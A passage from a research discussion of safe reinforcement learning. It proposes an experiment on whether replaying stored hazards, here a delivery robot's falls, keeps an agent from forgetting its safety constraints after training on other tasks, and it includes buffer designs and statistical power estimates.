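An on-policy agent could rehearse old violations the way *Self-ReSET* replays recent ones, because acting again from a stored starting point produces data from the current policy. The program must be able to reset the environment to that point, which is easier in software than in the physical world.

Such rehearsal would produce few corrections while the agent behaves well, because the algorithm in *Self-ReSET* learns only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. With eight attempts per situation and a 1% chance of a violation in each, about 8% of groups contain at least one violation. If the chance rises to 10%, about 57% do. Rehearsing old situations would therefore use computing time even when it taught the agent little, but the training signal would grow automatically if violations became more common.

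### A fair test

A direct test of hazard replay could simulate the parcel robot's history. The robot trains in the office for 5 million steps and falls 5,000 times. It then does three jobs of the same length in buildings without stairs and returns to the office. Every method uses the same off-policy algorithm and a million slots of memory. All except the plain FIFO buffer keep the latest 950,000 steps and reserve the other 50,000 slots for a protected store, which supplies 10% of every batch.

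| Protected store | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| None (plain FIFO buffer) | How much the robot forgets without protection |
| Reservoir sample of all steps | Whether the usual remedy for forgetting is enough |
| Safe office driving only | Whether any reminder of the office is enough |
| Falls, each with the nine steps before it | Whether hazards need special protection |
| Half falls with their approaches, half safe office driving | Whether a mixture avoids overcaution |

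The most important comparison is between replaying safe office driving and replaying stored falls. If both work equally well, the benefit comes from remembering the office, and the designer needn't select violations. The reservoir would contain only about 12 falls by the end, so it would show how much so few can help. The driving experiments by Isele and Cosgun come closest to this design, but they counted successful crossings and didn't measure a separate cost. A further method could replay generated falls, because *Hazard Compression* doesn't establish whether its generator adds anything to replaying the stored ones directly.

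The robot needs three jobs without stairs because existing task sequences are too short to push old experience out of a large buffer. HalfCheetah trained for at most 2 million steps without its intact body, while the replay buffer held 5 million. The jobs also have to require different behaviour from the office job. Coursey and colleagues found that when only the robot's mass or friction changed, it could learn a single policy that worked for every task, so there was nothing to forget.

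The Lagrange multiplier should stay fixed at its office value throughout, because letting it decay during the stair-free jobs could hide the differences between the buffers.

On the return, the robot should first make its deliveries with learning switched off, so that its falls reflect only what it remembers. Then the researchers switch learning on and count how many more times it falls before it is safe again. A visit to the hospital would separately show whether the robot can apply what it remembers to a staircase it has never seen.

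To compare methods at equal reward, the researchers could train each one with several cost limits, plot falls against deliveries on the return, and compare the number of falls at the same number of deliveries. Discarding the robots that deliver too little would be easier, but it would hide the failures of a method that often produces such robots and does well only in lucky runs.

Five runs per method are probably too few. In several of the HalfCheetah results, the standard deviation of the cost is about as large as the mean or larger. If the two are equal, an experiment needs about 40 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting that a method halves the number of falls, at the usual 5% significance level. A full HalfCheetah sequence took four to six hours per run on Coursey and colleagues' computer, so 40 runs per method is practical for small simulated robots but not for real ones.

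An easier first step would be to rerun the published HalfCheetah experiments, whose code is public, and record the safety cost of the first 20 episodes after each return to the intact body. This would at least measure how much safety the existing methods lose.
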